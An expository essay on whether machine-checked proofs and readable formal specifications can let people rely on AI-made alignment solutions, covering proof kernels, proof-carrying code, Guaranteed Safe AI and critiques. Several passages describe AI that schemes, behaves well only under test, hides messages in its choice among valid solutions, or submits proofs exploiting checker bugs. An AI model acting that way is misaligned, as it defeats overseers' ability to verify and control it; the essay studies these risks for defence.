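# Machine-checked proofs and readable specifications as a substitute for understanding AI-made alignment solutions

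## How a small program can check a proof that nobody has read

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as people intend. An alignment solution is a method, design or finished system that a person or another AI offers as a way to do this. Such a solution might work for reasons that no human can follow, and people would then have to decide whether to rely on it. One proposal is to have the AI prove that its solution meets a formal specification, which states in a language with exact rules of meaning what the system must do or must never do. Humans read the specification, and a program small enough for them to understand completely checks the proof, so nobody has to understand the proof or the solution.

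Since the late 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have built proof assistants, which are programs in which people write statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are three in current use. A program that sorts lists is far simpler than an AI, so we can use it to see more easily what a checked proof establishes and what it leaves open.

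### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal language defines which strings of symbols count as statements, and a short list of rules defines which statements follow from which. One rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A". Another allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". Barendregt and Wiedijk fit the rules for ordinary logical reasoning into one small table in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. A formal proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and reaches its conclusion by applying these rules repeatedly. To check a step, a program compares the symbols with the rule's pattern, which requires no information about what A and B mean.

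Finding a proof is harder than checking one. At every step a prover can continue in infinitely many ways, most of them useless. Although a procedure can always tell whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary statement has a proof.

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof-checking systems, compared a theorem prover to an automated professor and a checker to an automated student. The professor does the harder work but may choose the topics, while the student has to follow whatever is presented. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* also compares checking a proof with checking the record of a chess game. A program can find an illegal move in a grandmaster's game without being able to play well. De Bruijn thought one difference instructive. A chess checker keeps track of the position on the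 board and tests each move against it, while a proof checker has only the text so far and the rules for what may come next.

### One sorting program and two specifications

Suppose someone wants a program *f* that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down this specification: for every input list, the output is in increasing order. In symbols:

∀ xs. Sorted(f(xs))

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order and so counts as sorted. The proof is about one line long, and any working checker will correctly accept it.

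The repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input:

∀ xs. Sorted(f(xs)) ∧ SameItems(f(xs), xs)

Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program still returns nothing. Because the three numbers are missing, the new statement about this program is false, and nobody can prove it. The program and the checker are the same as before, and only the statement people wanted proved has changed.

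"The same items" has to mean that each item occurs equally often in both lists. If it meant only that every number in one list also occurs in the other, a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would pass. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the weaker test for lists without repeated elements. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online programming course that uses Lean, requires equal counts, then proves that insertion sort, a simple sorting method, meets the specification. The proof first shows that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted, then that inserting neither loses nor duplicates anything, and extends both results to lists of any length. Someone who trusts Lean can skip the proof and read only the definition of a correct sort, along with the definitions it uses. They should read the formal version rather than rely on the chapter's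 English commentary, which wrongly says that a program returning the empty list would satisfy the same-items condition taken alone.

A specification, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines it, is a proposition about a program's input and output only. It consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition relating the input to the output. Because it does not constrain how the program works, the same specification applies to insertion sort and to a million lines of sorting code that no one can read. This is why the approach is attractive for alignment solutions that humans cannot follow.

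It also splits the work into two jobs. Verification shows that a system meets a given specification. Specification validation checks whether the specification describes what people want. The empty-list program passed verification, but its specification was wrong. Pollack (1997) made the same distinction for mathematics in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asking separately whether a text is a derivation in the formal system and whether the statement it derives is the theorem its author claims.

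A checker can do the first job but not the second. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains that a specification can be tested only against the user's judgment, since the intent is in the user's head. The empty-list problem also occurs outside textbooks. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4, a language model, wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated test then found that the empty list satisfied it, because it never required every shared element to appear in the result. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" corrected the specification.

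### Where the trust goes

Proof assistants are large programs, so they have bugs. Two designs keep those bugs from producing false theorems, and both rely on a kernel, the small part of the system that checks whether each step follows the rules.

De Bruijn's solution was to write down the whole proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) distinguishes the proof script, the high-level text a person types, from the proof object, the low-level construction made from the rules of the logic. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs without relying on how they were made. The proof object may run to many megabytes, but the checker is small enough for a logician to inspect, and a sceptic can write their own.

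The other design, known as the LCF design, dates from the 1970s. Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and proof objects filled it. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the system carry out each step and then discard it. To stop anyone from passing off an arbitrary formula as a theorem, Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data in the programming language. The only ready-made values of this type are axioms, and the only operations that produce new ones are the rules of inference, so whatever has the type "theorem" must have come from a proof. This saves memory, but as Paulson notes, it leaves no certificate for a sceptic to check elsewhere.

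People disagree about how much the certificate is worth. Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* points out that even Coq stores only instructions from which its checker can rebuild a complete derivation, and argues that storing the full version would gain little. It holds that a second, independent kernel does add confidence. But the essay assumes cooperating mathematicians and sets aside cases where the supplier of the proof may be an adversary, which include proofs from an AI that people do not yet trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the category "malicious", along with code written to trick the user. Under the LCF design, a doubter has to rerun the author's script, which is a program that can do other things while it runs. De Bruijn's arrangement instead supplies a proof object, which is only data, and that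 seems a good reason to prefer it for AI-written proofs, however much storage it needs.

Lean now comes close to it. In a 2026 talk, the project behind Lean listed several independent kernels written in different programming languages, reasoning that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes one of these kernels, which can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel.

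### Proof-carrying code

The closest precedent for the alignment proposal is proof-carrying code, a technique from computer security. Someone who wants to run a program from a source they do not trust publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must send the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work of producing the proof, and the recipient does not have to trust the supplier.

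Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to learn how little the recipient has to trust. Their policy was that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never touches memory outside a permitted range. To a checker, such a program is just a sequence of whole numbers, so the team first had to define what the processor does with them. They described the state of the machine by its registers *r* and its memory *m*, and each instruction by a relation between one state and the next. An instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 into register 1, for example, gives

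r′(1) = r(2) + r(3), with every other register and all of memory unchanged.

Forbidden actions have no next state, which makes safety easy to define. A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a next state, and a program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, it starts in a safe state. Everything the recipient must trust came to 2,668 lines.

| Part of the trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
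| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of "safe" | 105 |
| Program code that reads the definitions | 428 |
| Program code that checks proof steps | 167 |
| Remaining program code | 208 |

For comparison, the systems that ran Java programs safely at the time needed between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of trusted code. The checker went through a test proof of 287,285 lines, more than a hundred times its own length, in 9.4 seconds on an ordinary computer of the day.

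In the table, the code that checks proof steps is tiny, while the specification takes up about 70 percent of the total and mostly describes the processor. The team called "is the proved theorem meaningful?" the most important question about the system's link to the real world. They could run a proof through a second checker, but they had no second version of the specification to compare it with.

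### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the statement and every definition the statement uses. If the definition of "sorted" is wrong, for example, the checker verifies the wrong theorem. A definition used only inside the proof can do no harm, because the checker examines it. This part of the base is a few lines for the sorting program and was well over a thousand lines for Appel and colleagues.

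A stranger who can add axioms to a proof can add one that proves anything. Lean's comparator, a tool for judging proofs from strangers, guards against this and against proofs of a different statement from the one requested. The user writes the theorem, the stranger supplies the proof, and the tool confirms that the proof is of that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. In Lean's example configuration, the permitted axioms are Lean's three standard ones. The kernel must also be free of soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People found such bugs in 2026.

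The kernel is itself a program, so the compiler that translates it and the hardware that runs it must also be trusted. Appel and colleagues took seriously the possibility that an adversary had written the compiler to plant a flaw in the checker. Their remedy was to keep the checker small enough that a patient person could read the compiled code, which was about 3,900 machine instructions. De Bruijn saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, though he thought computers were better than people at this kind of checking in every respect.

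The last item is the match between the formal description and the real object. A proof about the Sparc chip is a proof about 1,465 lines that describe it. If the real chip behaves differently, the program may crash even though the theorem is true. Engineers can narrow this gap by testing, for instance by turning the description into a simulator and comparing it with the chip, as Appel and colleagues suggested. No proof can close the gap, because the chip is a physical thing. Paulson calls the fit between a formal definition and real-world constraints "inherently imprecise", and complains of security proofs in which researchers had formalised the problem in a dubious way that favoured the result they wanted.

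### What a proof about alignment could be about

How much this last item matters depends on what the proof is about, and "a proof that the AI is aligned" could be about at least three different things.

The claim to be proved could be a theorem behind a training method: under certain assumptions, any system trained in a certain way will have a certain property. This is ordinary mathematics, so the checker can settle it completely, but an actual training run, with its finite data and shortcuts, may not satisfy the assumptions. Similarly, a theorem about an idealised sorting method can be true even if somebody has programmed the method wrongly.

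The statement being proved could be about a piece of software, as in the sorting example and in proof-carrying code. It then concerns the exact program that will run, so no error can enter when a method is turned into a program. The proof needs an exact description of the programming language or the processor, which people can write because people designed them. A trained neural network is also software in this sense, because it is a fixed calculation on numbers. But it is difficult to define good behavior in terms of the network's input and output numbers.

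The proof could instead be about a deployed system's effects on the world, for example that it will not cause some kind of harm. Most people who ask whether an AI is safe have this in mind. Such a statement needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. This model would serve the same purpose as the description of the Sparc did for Appel and colleagues. They needed 1,005 lines to describe what the instructions of one processor do, and its designers had already specified its behaviour. Nobody has a comparable specification for the people and institutions among which an AI would act.

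## The case that a specification and a checker are enough

Proof-carrying code lets a computer run a program whose author nobody trusts. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose extending this to everything a very capable AI designs, writes or recommends. They start from the premise that an AI cannot prove a false statement, however clever it becomes. It can lie about its motives and behave well whenever people test it, but it cannot produce a valid proof that a program meets a specification if the program does not. People could then use the AI's work without first finding out whether the AI is aligned.

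The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the search manageable, partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, there are about a trillion candidates, but a prover that can look for the two halves separately has only about two million to try.

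They divide the work into four jobs: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans write the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. AI can do the other three jobs, but it is not allowed to write the proof checker.

The plan also needs hardware that will not run code without a proof. Suppose a terrorist wants an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to synthesise it and drones to spread it. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. They concede that nobody yet knows how to formalise "don't harm humans". They would begin with properties that are easy to state, such as "nobody can enter this computer system without valid credentials".

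They also call their approach the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct for a finite machine, but the proof of a true safety property may be little better than a list of every state the machine can reach, and a kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states. A system could be safe and have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. They argue more convincingly that an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot manufacture a valid proof of a falsehood. That is a good reason to prefer proofs where people can get them, but it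 doesn't show that nothing else could work.

### Moving what a network knows into proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove much about a large language model directly, because its inner workings look too messy. They would use neural networks to make discoveries, then run ordinary software instead of the networks. In their view, networks have an advantage in learning because training can adjust each number in the network slightly in whichever direction reduces its errors, while a search through all possible Python programs cannot be guided this way. After training, the network is only one way to do a calculation, and they see no reason why good conventional code should do it worse.

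The network could write the code itself, much as a physicist who cannot inspect her own brain can still write down a law of motion. Alternatively, a second AI could reconstruct the algorithm from the network's internal numbers. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a network able to explain itself well may have to be as intelligent as the systems people fear, in which case the method would come too late.

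Tegmark is more hopeful about this in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025). He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. Cats cannot write code, while people can put a modest part of what they know into code. If a brilliant researcher invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls. The comparison of cats with people is suggestive, but it is not a measurement of networks. Even if the conjecture is true, a more intelligent system also knows more, so the amount it cannot export could grow while the share shrinks. Whether anyone can extract code from large networks at all is a separate question.

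Tegmark's figures concern a later stage of the plan, which he calls vericoding, where a human supplies a formal specification and an AI writes the code and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,504 specifications in three languages for testing this. Language models available at the time succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

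These results show that AI can already do much of the coding and proving when somebody else has written the specification. They do not test whether it can extract knowledge from a network. The highest figure also comes from a system without the small checker Tegmark describes. Dafny and Verus pass their proofs to Z3, an automatic solver far larger than 300 lines of Python. Only the Lean figure, the lowest of the three, comes from a system in which a small kernel checks an explicit proof. The three sets of problems differ, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much using a small checker lowers the success rate.

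### World model, specification and verifier

Code that meets its specification can still do harm when it controls a laboratory or a power grid. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a framework that covers effects on the world as well as the behaviour of software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require a world model, a safety specification that defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or one particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model. If π is the AI, φ the specification and 𝓜 a set of world models that people consider possible, a typical certificate establishes that

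P_M(π violates φ) ≤ δ for every M in 𝓜

where δ is the level of risk that society has agreed to accept. A proof that violations are impossible is the case δ = 0. This asks for less than Tegmark did in an earlier talk. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, explains on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that the world model is separate from any picture of the world the AI may have formed in training. How much the world model has to contain depends on the task. For an AI that translates C programs into Rust, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the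 specification is that nobody receives a sequence they could use to make a pathogen, and the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 for one component is not equivalent to level 4 for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
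|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
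| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
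| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, concentrated where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For AI-made alignment solutions, the important step is from 9 to 10, because only level 10 requires humans to understand the proof. They say in a footnote that level 9 is enough when the guarantee is a formal proof, since people can rely on a simple checker, but they say the world model should ideally be something people can understand.

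They think this is a good use of human effort, and compare it with chess. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well, and the relevant part of the world may likewise be easier to understand than an AI that acts skilfully in it. They accept that this may be true only in some domains.

Human behaviour is difficult to model accurately, because such a model would be complicated enough to count as a general AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for all of them. They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over a thousand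 steps, this guarantee is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. They would therefore approve systems for limited periods, watch for signs that the model is wrong, and have a simpler backup ready to take over.

Ammann (2025), a supporter of the framework, describes it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as high-security containment rather than a way to prove that an AI is aligned. The aim is to get useful work out of a dangerous AI without trying to shape its goals. Ammann doubts that the framework suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and considers power grids and supply chains better candidates. In a comment beneath the post, the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, and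 AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. The objection is fair when the framework is used to support proofs of alignment, because a proof about a power grid is little evidence of whether people can specify what an aligned AI would do.

### Why its supporters think testing falls short

Testers can find failures, but they cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code.

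Testing can support a numerical estimate of the failure rate if future conditions resemble the test, but showing that the rate is very low takes a lot of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the result rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about three per million miles. Ruling out rates a thousand times lower would take a thousand times as many failure-free miles. Future conditions may also differ from the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

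Advanced AI gives stronger reasons to expect behaviour in testing to differ from behaviour in use. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A powerful AI will also change the world it works in, creating situations that no tester could have sampled. A proof holds for every input covered by its statement, including those nobody thought to test. This avoids the problem of an AI behaving differently under test, but changes in the world remain a problem if the world model does not allow for them.

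Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, which they say became safer because engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding of their field. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate today is below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports explicit models and stated tolerances, but bridge builders improved safety without machine-checked proofs and used theory that humans understood.

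### The argument as a list of premises

Applied to an alignment solution that nobody understands, the proposal comes to this:

1. A checker that people understand will reject every invalid proof, including one that an AI has designed to exploit a bug. The attacks on proof checkers in 2026 bear on this.
2. People can express in a formal language the properties that would make it safe to rely on the solution. The evidence here is the work on defining harm, deception, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and power-seeking.
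3. People can tell whether the formal statement says what they mean. Experiments with people reading specifications test this.
4. If the statement concerns effects on the world, the world model includes everything relevant or puts a sound limit on its own errors. Critics doubt this most; Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the framework has only moved the problem around.
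5. An AI can find a solution that meets the specification, and a proof that it does. The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 and attempts to verify neural networks bear on this.
6. The system that people run is the one the proof describes, and nothing else the AI produces can affect the world. Work on securing the software and hardware around an AI bears on this.

It follows that people can rely on the solution without understanding it and without trusting the AI that made it.

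If premise 5 is false, the checker rejects whatever the AI submits, and people lose only time and money, though the failures could tempt them to weaken the specification until the AI can satisfy it. If any other premise is false, they may accept a dangerous system and believe they have a guarantee. Supporters often cite progress in automated proving. This progress is evidence for premise 5, so it makes the proposal more useful but not safer.

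Premise 6 has a subtler problem. Many different solutions may satisfy one specification, and an untrusted AI can choose among them for its own purposes, for example to send a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a question with a single right answer. It is much harder for an alignment method or a program, because a program can be written in endless ways that do the same thing, and the proposal was attractive largely because a specification leaves the method open. Ammann also suggests a weaker measure, limiting how much information the choice can carry.

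### Why people who want AI to do alignment research like it

Human alignment researchers are few and slow compared with AI. If AI soon does most of the work of making AI more capable, safety research may have to move just as fast. In a 2025 essay on automating safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that evaluation is a central obstacle, because people can't train or trust an AI researcher if they can't tell good work from bad.

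Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's paper partly because we know the colleague was trying to get it right. We may not know this about an AI, so we have to scrutinize the work itself more closely. A checked proof is an extreme case, because how it was produced does not matter.

Carlsmith credits the natural sciences' good record to experiments and formal methods, which help people judge research. He uses the term "conceptual research" for work that can use neither, such as philosophy and futurism. People can only think and argue about such work, and they keep disagreeing. He is therefore more hopeful about getting good experimental or formally checkable work than good conceptual work from an AI that may be scheming (deceiving people to gain power). He would use the work that people can evaluate well to build better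 ways of evaluating the rest.

This gives the proposal limited support. Carlsmith counts ordinary human checking of mathematics as a formal method, and he considers formal methods less central than experiments in most empirical alignment research. He also lists "formalizing alignment-relevant concepts more clearly" as conceptual research. By his classification, a proof could spare people from evaluating an AI's solution, but writing the specification would be conceptual research, the kind of work people evaluate worst.

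### Designing systems so that a proof exists

Some critics argue that computer science rules the project out. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then does something harmful. The program does harm only if the computation finishes. A procedure that always recognised harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

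Supporters reply that they don't need to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. Omohundro proposes designing systems from the start so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety rules.

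The proof-carrying arrangement strengthens this reply because the checker only has to decide whether a proof is valid, not whether a program is safe. It accepts a program that comes with a valid proof and rejects all others, including harmless programs whose developers could not find a proof. Rice's theorem rules out only tests that are right about every program, so it allows a checker that wrongly rejects some harmless ones.

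This approach requires people to do without some systems that would have been safe, and these may include the most capable ones. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under their strict definitions, no AI can have all three of these properties: it never makes a false claim, people trust that it never will, and it always matches or exceeds human ability. A supporter can accept the theorem and give up the last property, letting the AI decline some problems that a human could solve. The theorem doesn't settle how much ability would be lost in practice. The design reply also offers little help with a network already trained without a proof in mind. Someone would have to find a proof afterward or rebuild what the network does in a form that allows one.

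## The case that alignment cannot be fully specified

A checker can only check a proof of a claim that people have stated. Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can state formally what would make an alignment solution safe to rely on. Dalrymple and colleagues support the proposal but concede that a written specification may differ from what people intend, and that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. Where people cannot define the behaviour they want, Dalrymple and colleagues would combine several specifications or learn one from data, and accept a weaker guarantee.

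The strongest version of the critics' view is that deciding whether to deploy an AI takes judgement about uncertain evidence, so no theorem would settle the matter, however good automated provers become.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a detailed argument of this kind. They work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, and examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research on aligning the next. Before deploying a new agent, people need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

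P(the new agent is not scheming | all the evidence)

They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong.

A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though they would struggle to write down how. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what a body of research implies.

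Researchers can usually measure progress in AI capabilities by training a model, running a benchmark and seeing whether the score went up. In alignment, they want to know whether an AI will turn against people once it can do serious harm, and they cannot safely give it the opportunity. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and warning signs in the AI's internal states. Somebody then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about the AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. A proof that the AI passes every honesty test in some formally defined class would strengthen the evidence, but somebody would still have to make that judgement.

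Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, and later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But an error in a safety assessment may lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

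Even if every piece of research is sound, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent is not scheming, and all relying on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the odds of scheming are even before anyone reads the papers. An honest agent would certainly pass the test in each paper, while a schemer would pass with probability one half. If *q* is the chance that a schemer passes all ten, then

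P(scheming | ten passes) = q / (1 + q)

If the tests are independent, *q* is (1/2)^10 and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose the ten papers and their results are the same, but there is a one in ten chance that their shared theory is false, and if it is false, a schemer would pass every test. Then *q* is slightly above 0.1 and the probability of scheming is about 9 percent.

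A proof assistant could verify this arithmetic but not the one chance in ten, which someone has to supply as a premise, along with every other way the papers might fail together. Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are harder to spot, and a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to draw networks of the dependencies between pieces of evidence, as engineers do when they write safety cases, but these networks can only include dependencies that somebody has noticed.

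The same difficulty affects methods in which AIs help people judge other AIs' work. In debate, two AIs argue over a claim, and a human may need to judge only one disputed step. This works if the claim can be broken into a deductive argument, where the conclusion holds if every step does. But in a safety assessment, each step yields a probability, and the conclusion depends on how the probabilities are related.

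Bowkis and colleagues have not proved that a theorem could never replace this judgement. They allow for an extreme case in which a single experiment settles whether an agent is scheming, and a proof could do the same. If someone defined scheming for a trained network and proved that a particular network does not scheme, there would be no separate pieces of evidence to combine. Their argument therefore depends on nobody having such a definition. Without one, people can only prove related facts and then judge what those facts together imply about scheming.

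A proof checker would also remove some of the errors they fear. They expect that training AI researchers on human approval will leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and that alignment solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments no human can follow. A sound kernel would reject invalid inferences in both cases, but such mistakes and arguments could still mislead the people who decide whether the theorem's assumptions are true.

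### Concepts that nobody has defined

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, alignment researchers debated whether anyone could write the missing definition. John Wentworth, who argued there for proofs, called the difficulty "more conceptual than technical". People lack a rigorous way to express many basic ideas, such as what it means for a physical system to want something. Any definition of scheming that mentions a hidden objective needs this idea.

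Wentworth used sorting to explain why he expected the proofs themselves to be manageable. A proof that a sorting program is correct relies on an insight into what "sorted" means, rather than on checking every possible list. The insight is that a list is sorted if a fairly small set of comparisons between pairs of items hold. The same insight helps someone design the program, so the proof takes little extra work. Wentworth expected that once researchers understood what "aligned" means, a team of experts could likewise reliably produce the proofs in a year or two.

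This is encouraging about proofs in general, but it weakens the case for having an AI supply them. If Wentworth is right, most of the insight goes into stating the goal, so the AI would be saving people the easier part of the work. Wentworth also valued proofs mainly as evidence that the designers understand their system, and a proof that an AI wrote and no human has read is not evidence of that.

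Sorting may be a misleading example, however. A schoolchild can understand the statement of Fermat's last theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. If the definition of alignment is also short but very hard to satisfy, an AI that finds the solution and the proof would save people nearly all the work. Without that definition, nobody can say whether alignment is more like sorting or Fermat's last theorem.

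The participant who had started the exchange doubted that a definition exists. On this view, notions such as "deception" and "aligned" have clear cases that people can reliably recognise, and unclear cases that no formal definition would sort correctly. Someone who watches Bob talk to Alice may be able to tell whether he is manipulating her, but a proof that Bob will never manipulate anyone has to cover every conversation he might have. Wentworth replied that designers would build the AI so that it always passes the check. But they would first need an exact statement of the check, and whether one exists was the point in dispute.

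An AI that learns the definition from people still needs a target to learn, and people have to get that target right. Wentworth compared this approach to asking a genie to study you for a year, find out what would make you happiest, and provide it. The wish is safe only if the genie already has the right idea of happiness. Another participant described an AI that pursues whatever a network trained on smiling faces recognises as a smile. In the laboratory it would make the scientists smile, but with enough power it would fill the universe with cameras pointed at smiley faces.

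Language models have since weakened this argument, because they learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text. A commenter on *Safety First*, a collection of statements about specifying safety, points out that even GPT-4 answered moral questions fairly well. But the commenter doubts that such a model's verdicts alone would stay reliable against a powerful system searching for plans that score well. A proof that an AI satisfies those verdicts would carry over any mistakes in them.

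Some participants in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* proposed proving less than full alignment. One suggested proving supporting claims, such as limits on certain errors a learning system can make, from a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Another suggested proving an AI safe within a mathematical model and testing the model's assumptions by experiment. A machine could check these proofs, but people would still have to judge whether the proved claims and tested assumptions together amount to safety, and the assumptions could turn out to be false together.

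### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, approaches the problem through the amount of communication it requires. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective *f*_j gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information, and exchange messages until any two of them, *i* and *k*, expect nearly the same score on every objective:

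|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ

Nayebi makes the agents perfectly rational, gives them unlimited computing power, and lets them communicate without noise or an adversary. Even so, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits

The required communication grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, *M*. With ten agents, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, apart from a constant factor. That would fit in a small computer file, but it is a minimum, and the true requirement may be far higher. The bound becomes prohibitive when *M* is astronomical. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine into about 10^30 states of the world, and if people's values required a separate objective for each state, no feasible amount of discussion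 would be enough. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people have to choose a small set.

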